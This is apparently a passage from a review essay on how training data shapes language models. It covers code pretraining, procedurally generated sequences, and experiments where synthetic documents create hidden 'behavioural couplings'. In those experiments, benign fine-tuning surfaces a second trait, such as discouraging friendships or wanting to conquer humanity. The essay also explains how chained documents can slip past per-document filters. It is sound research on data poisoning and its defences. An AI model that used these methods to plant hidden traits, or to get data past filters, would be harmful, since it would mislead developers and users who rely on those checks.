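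The two studies' results on knowledge are more compatible than they seem. The best model in the Cohere study finished its training on data that was almost all text, while Petty and colleagues mixed code and text throughout. The Cohere models also did worse on knowledge when the first half of training was pure code. Both studies' results fit the simple view that models learn facts from text, and that code helps as long as it doesn't replace too much of the text.

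More recent work looks at *tool calls*, short structured messages that request an action from another program. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) proposes that code-heavy pretraining helps small models write them because braces, colons and quotation marks are common in code and rare in prose, and because code teaches the rules for combining these symbols, such as closing every bracket. The bracket test above counts somewhat against the second reason, although those models had also been fine-tuned on the notation, which may have taught all of them to close brackets. The paper does not test its explanation with a controlled experiment.

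None of these studies tested whether pretraining on code helps a model carry out a function it has only read, so they don't show whether Python's advantage over English in fine-tuning comes from the model's familiarity with code or from the notation itself.

### Sequences generated by simple algorithms

Some papers use "procedural data" to mean sequences generated by simple rules. Unlike descriptions or worked examples, these sequences are meant to prepare a new model for ordinary pretraining, not to teach it a useful procedure.

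Shinnick and colleagues (2025) found that data generated by different algorithms prepares very small models for different tasks. Training on nested brackets helped models find an item in a long sequence, but training on brackets that matched without nesting did not. For multiplication, the best generated data prepared a model better than ordinary web text did. The researchers also combined the attention layers of a model that had learned to remove duplicates with the MLP layers of one that had learned to continue a pattern of zeros and ones. After fine-tuning, the combined model averaged 89% on four tasks, though results on some of them varied a lot between runs.

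Any pretraining might help just by giving the weights a better range of sizes. To test this, the researchers shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Most of the benefit disappeared for addition and for finding items. Some of it remained for sorting and for predicting ordinary language, so the sizes of the weights explained part of the benefit on those tasks.

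Much of the same team extended the work in January 2026 in *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026). They gave small models a list of 30 markers, each with a value, and asked for the value of one of them. Accuracy was about 10% without preparation and 98% after training on nested brackets. When the researchers repeated the preparation with the symbols in each sequence shuffled, accuracy fell back to about 10%. The models had evidently learned something from the order of the symbols, so extra training alone can't explain the gain.

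The effect carried over to ordinary pretraining. After training on 2.1 million generated tokens, a model reached the usual loss on web text with 55% of the usual 655 million tokens, so each generated token replaced about 140 ordinary ones. It needed 67% of the usual data for code, and 86% for mathematics after training on 10.4 million generated tokens. Adding more generated data did not always help.

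This large saving came from training runs thousands of times smaller than those for commercial models. The benefit persisted in models with up to 1.3 billion weights and 10.5 billion tokens of data, but it may shrink over trillions of tokens, because ordinary text could eventually teach the same skills. Jiang and colleagues name larger models as an important next step. This kind of data is no use to the company with the refund rules, because it can't teach any particular rule and has to come before the rest of the training.

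### Descriptions that shape conduct

Descriptions in training data can also affect a model's behavior in ways that no worked example demonstrated. In the experiments with fictitious chatbots, a description affected the model's answers when the prompt mentioned the chatbot or its maker. More recent work shows that descriptions can affect answers even when the prompt mentions neither.

In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) invented characters with two traits each. Ducky explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. Acaciawl is a harmless character whose favorite animal is the owl and whose favorite tree is the acacia.

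The researchers trained two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b, on 1,000 generated documents about one character, mixed with ordinary web text. The documents included encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. After this training, the models showed neither of the character's two traits. The researchers then trained them on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the first trait, such as explaining science like a duck. The models then also showed the second trait in 23% to 93% of their answers, depending on the model and the character. Models trained only on the questions and answers never showed the second trait.

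The researchers call this link a *behavioural coupling*. It depended on which trait they trained. When they taught Qwen an interest in chemistry or artificial intelligence instead of quantum mechanics, it spoke of conquering humanity in at most 10% of its answers. Across the three characters, training a related trait brought out the second trait 0% to 10% of the time, compared with 49% to 93% for the trait in the documents.

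Part of this precision may come from the documents. The instructions for writing about Acaciawl said that anyone who prefers another animal to the owl also prefers another tree to the acacia. The documents may therefore have described the link and its limits, not just shown the two traits together. Ordinary text rarely does this, so accidental links between traits may well be weaker. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the effect occurs in realistic pretraining data.

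A model can already show all these traits, like answering in German, so the study doesn't suggest that a model could learn the steps of Tarn in the same way. But as in Cook and colleagues' retroactive curriculum, harmless later training brought out the effect of something the model had only read.

Developers can also use descriptions of conduct deliberately. Hahm and colleagues cite *model spec midtraining*, a 2026 method in which a developer trains a model on documents about how it should behave before fine-tuning it on examples. The documents are meant to help the model generalize correctly from the examples. For the refund rules, this would mean training on texts that explain the policy and its purpose, and then on solved cases. Even if the method works for general conduct, it might not work for an exact procedure.

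### What filtering can remove

If descriptions can teach unwanted conduct, a developer might try to filter them out before training. Hahm and colleagues did not test a filter, but one of their experiments shows that it would also have to find descriptions linked to the conduct only indirectly. They added a second set of documents about a new character. For Ducky, the first set linked the rubber-duck style with discouraging friendships, and the second linked discouraging friendships with recommending whisky. After training on the duck style alone, Qwen recommended whisky in 64% of its answers. The equivalent figures for the other two characters were 71% and 100%.

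No single document linked ducks with whisky. The researchers checked this by having a model read every document in the combined data, including the web text, and it flagged none.

A filter for whisky recommendations, or for texts that discourage friendships, would have caught each relevant document individually. Filtering can therefore work when the developer knows which behaviour to look for and can recognise it in a single text. It is much weaker when each text looks harmless and only the combination causes problems. The experiment also doesn't show how few documents are enough, so it is unclear whether the ten documents left by a filter that catches 99% of 1,000 would still have an effect.

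Removing the description of a procedure from the training data may not stop a model from learning it. Models have worked out a function's rule from only its inputs and outputs, so solved examples can replace a missing definition. Removing whole categories of text is more thorough but has side effects. Petty and colleagues' results suggest that a developer who deleted all code to keep out dangerous programs would also make the model worse at arithmetic.

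Hahm and colleagues suppressed the second trait after training the model on the documents. They trained it to make 1,000 examples of the unwanted answers less likely, and the trait then stayed at 0% even after training on the first one. This also requires knowing what to suppress. Prompting is an easy way to look for it. When the researchers instructed Qwen to show the first trait, without a second stage of training, the other appeared in 45% to 56% of its answers. A developer could try many such instructions before fine-tuning a model, but would miss traits that appear only under instructions nobody thought to try.
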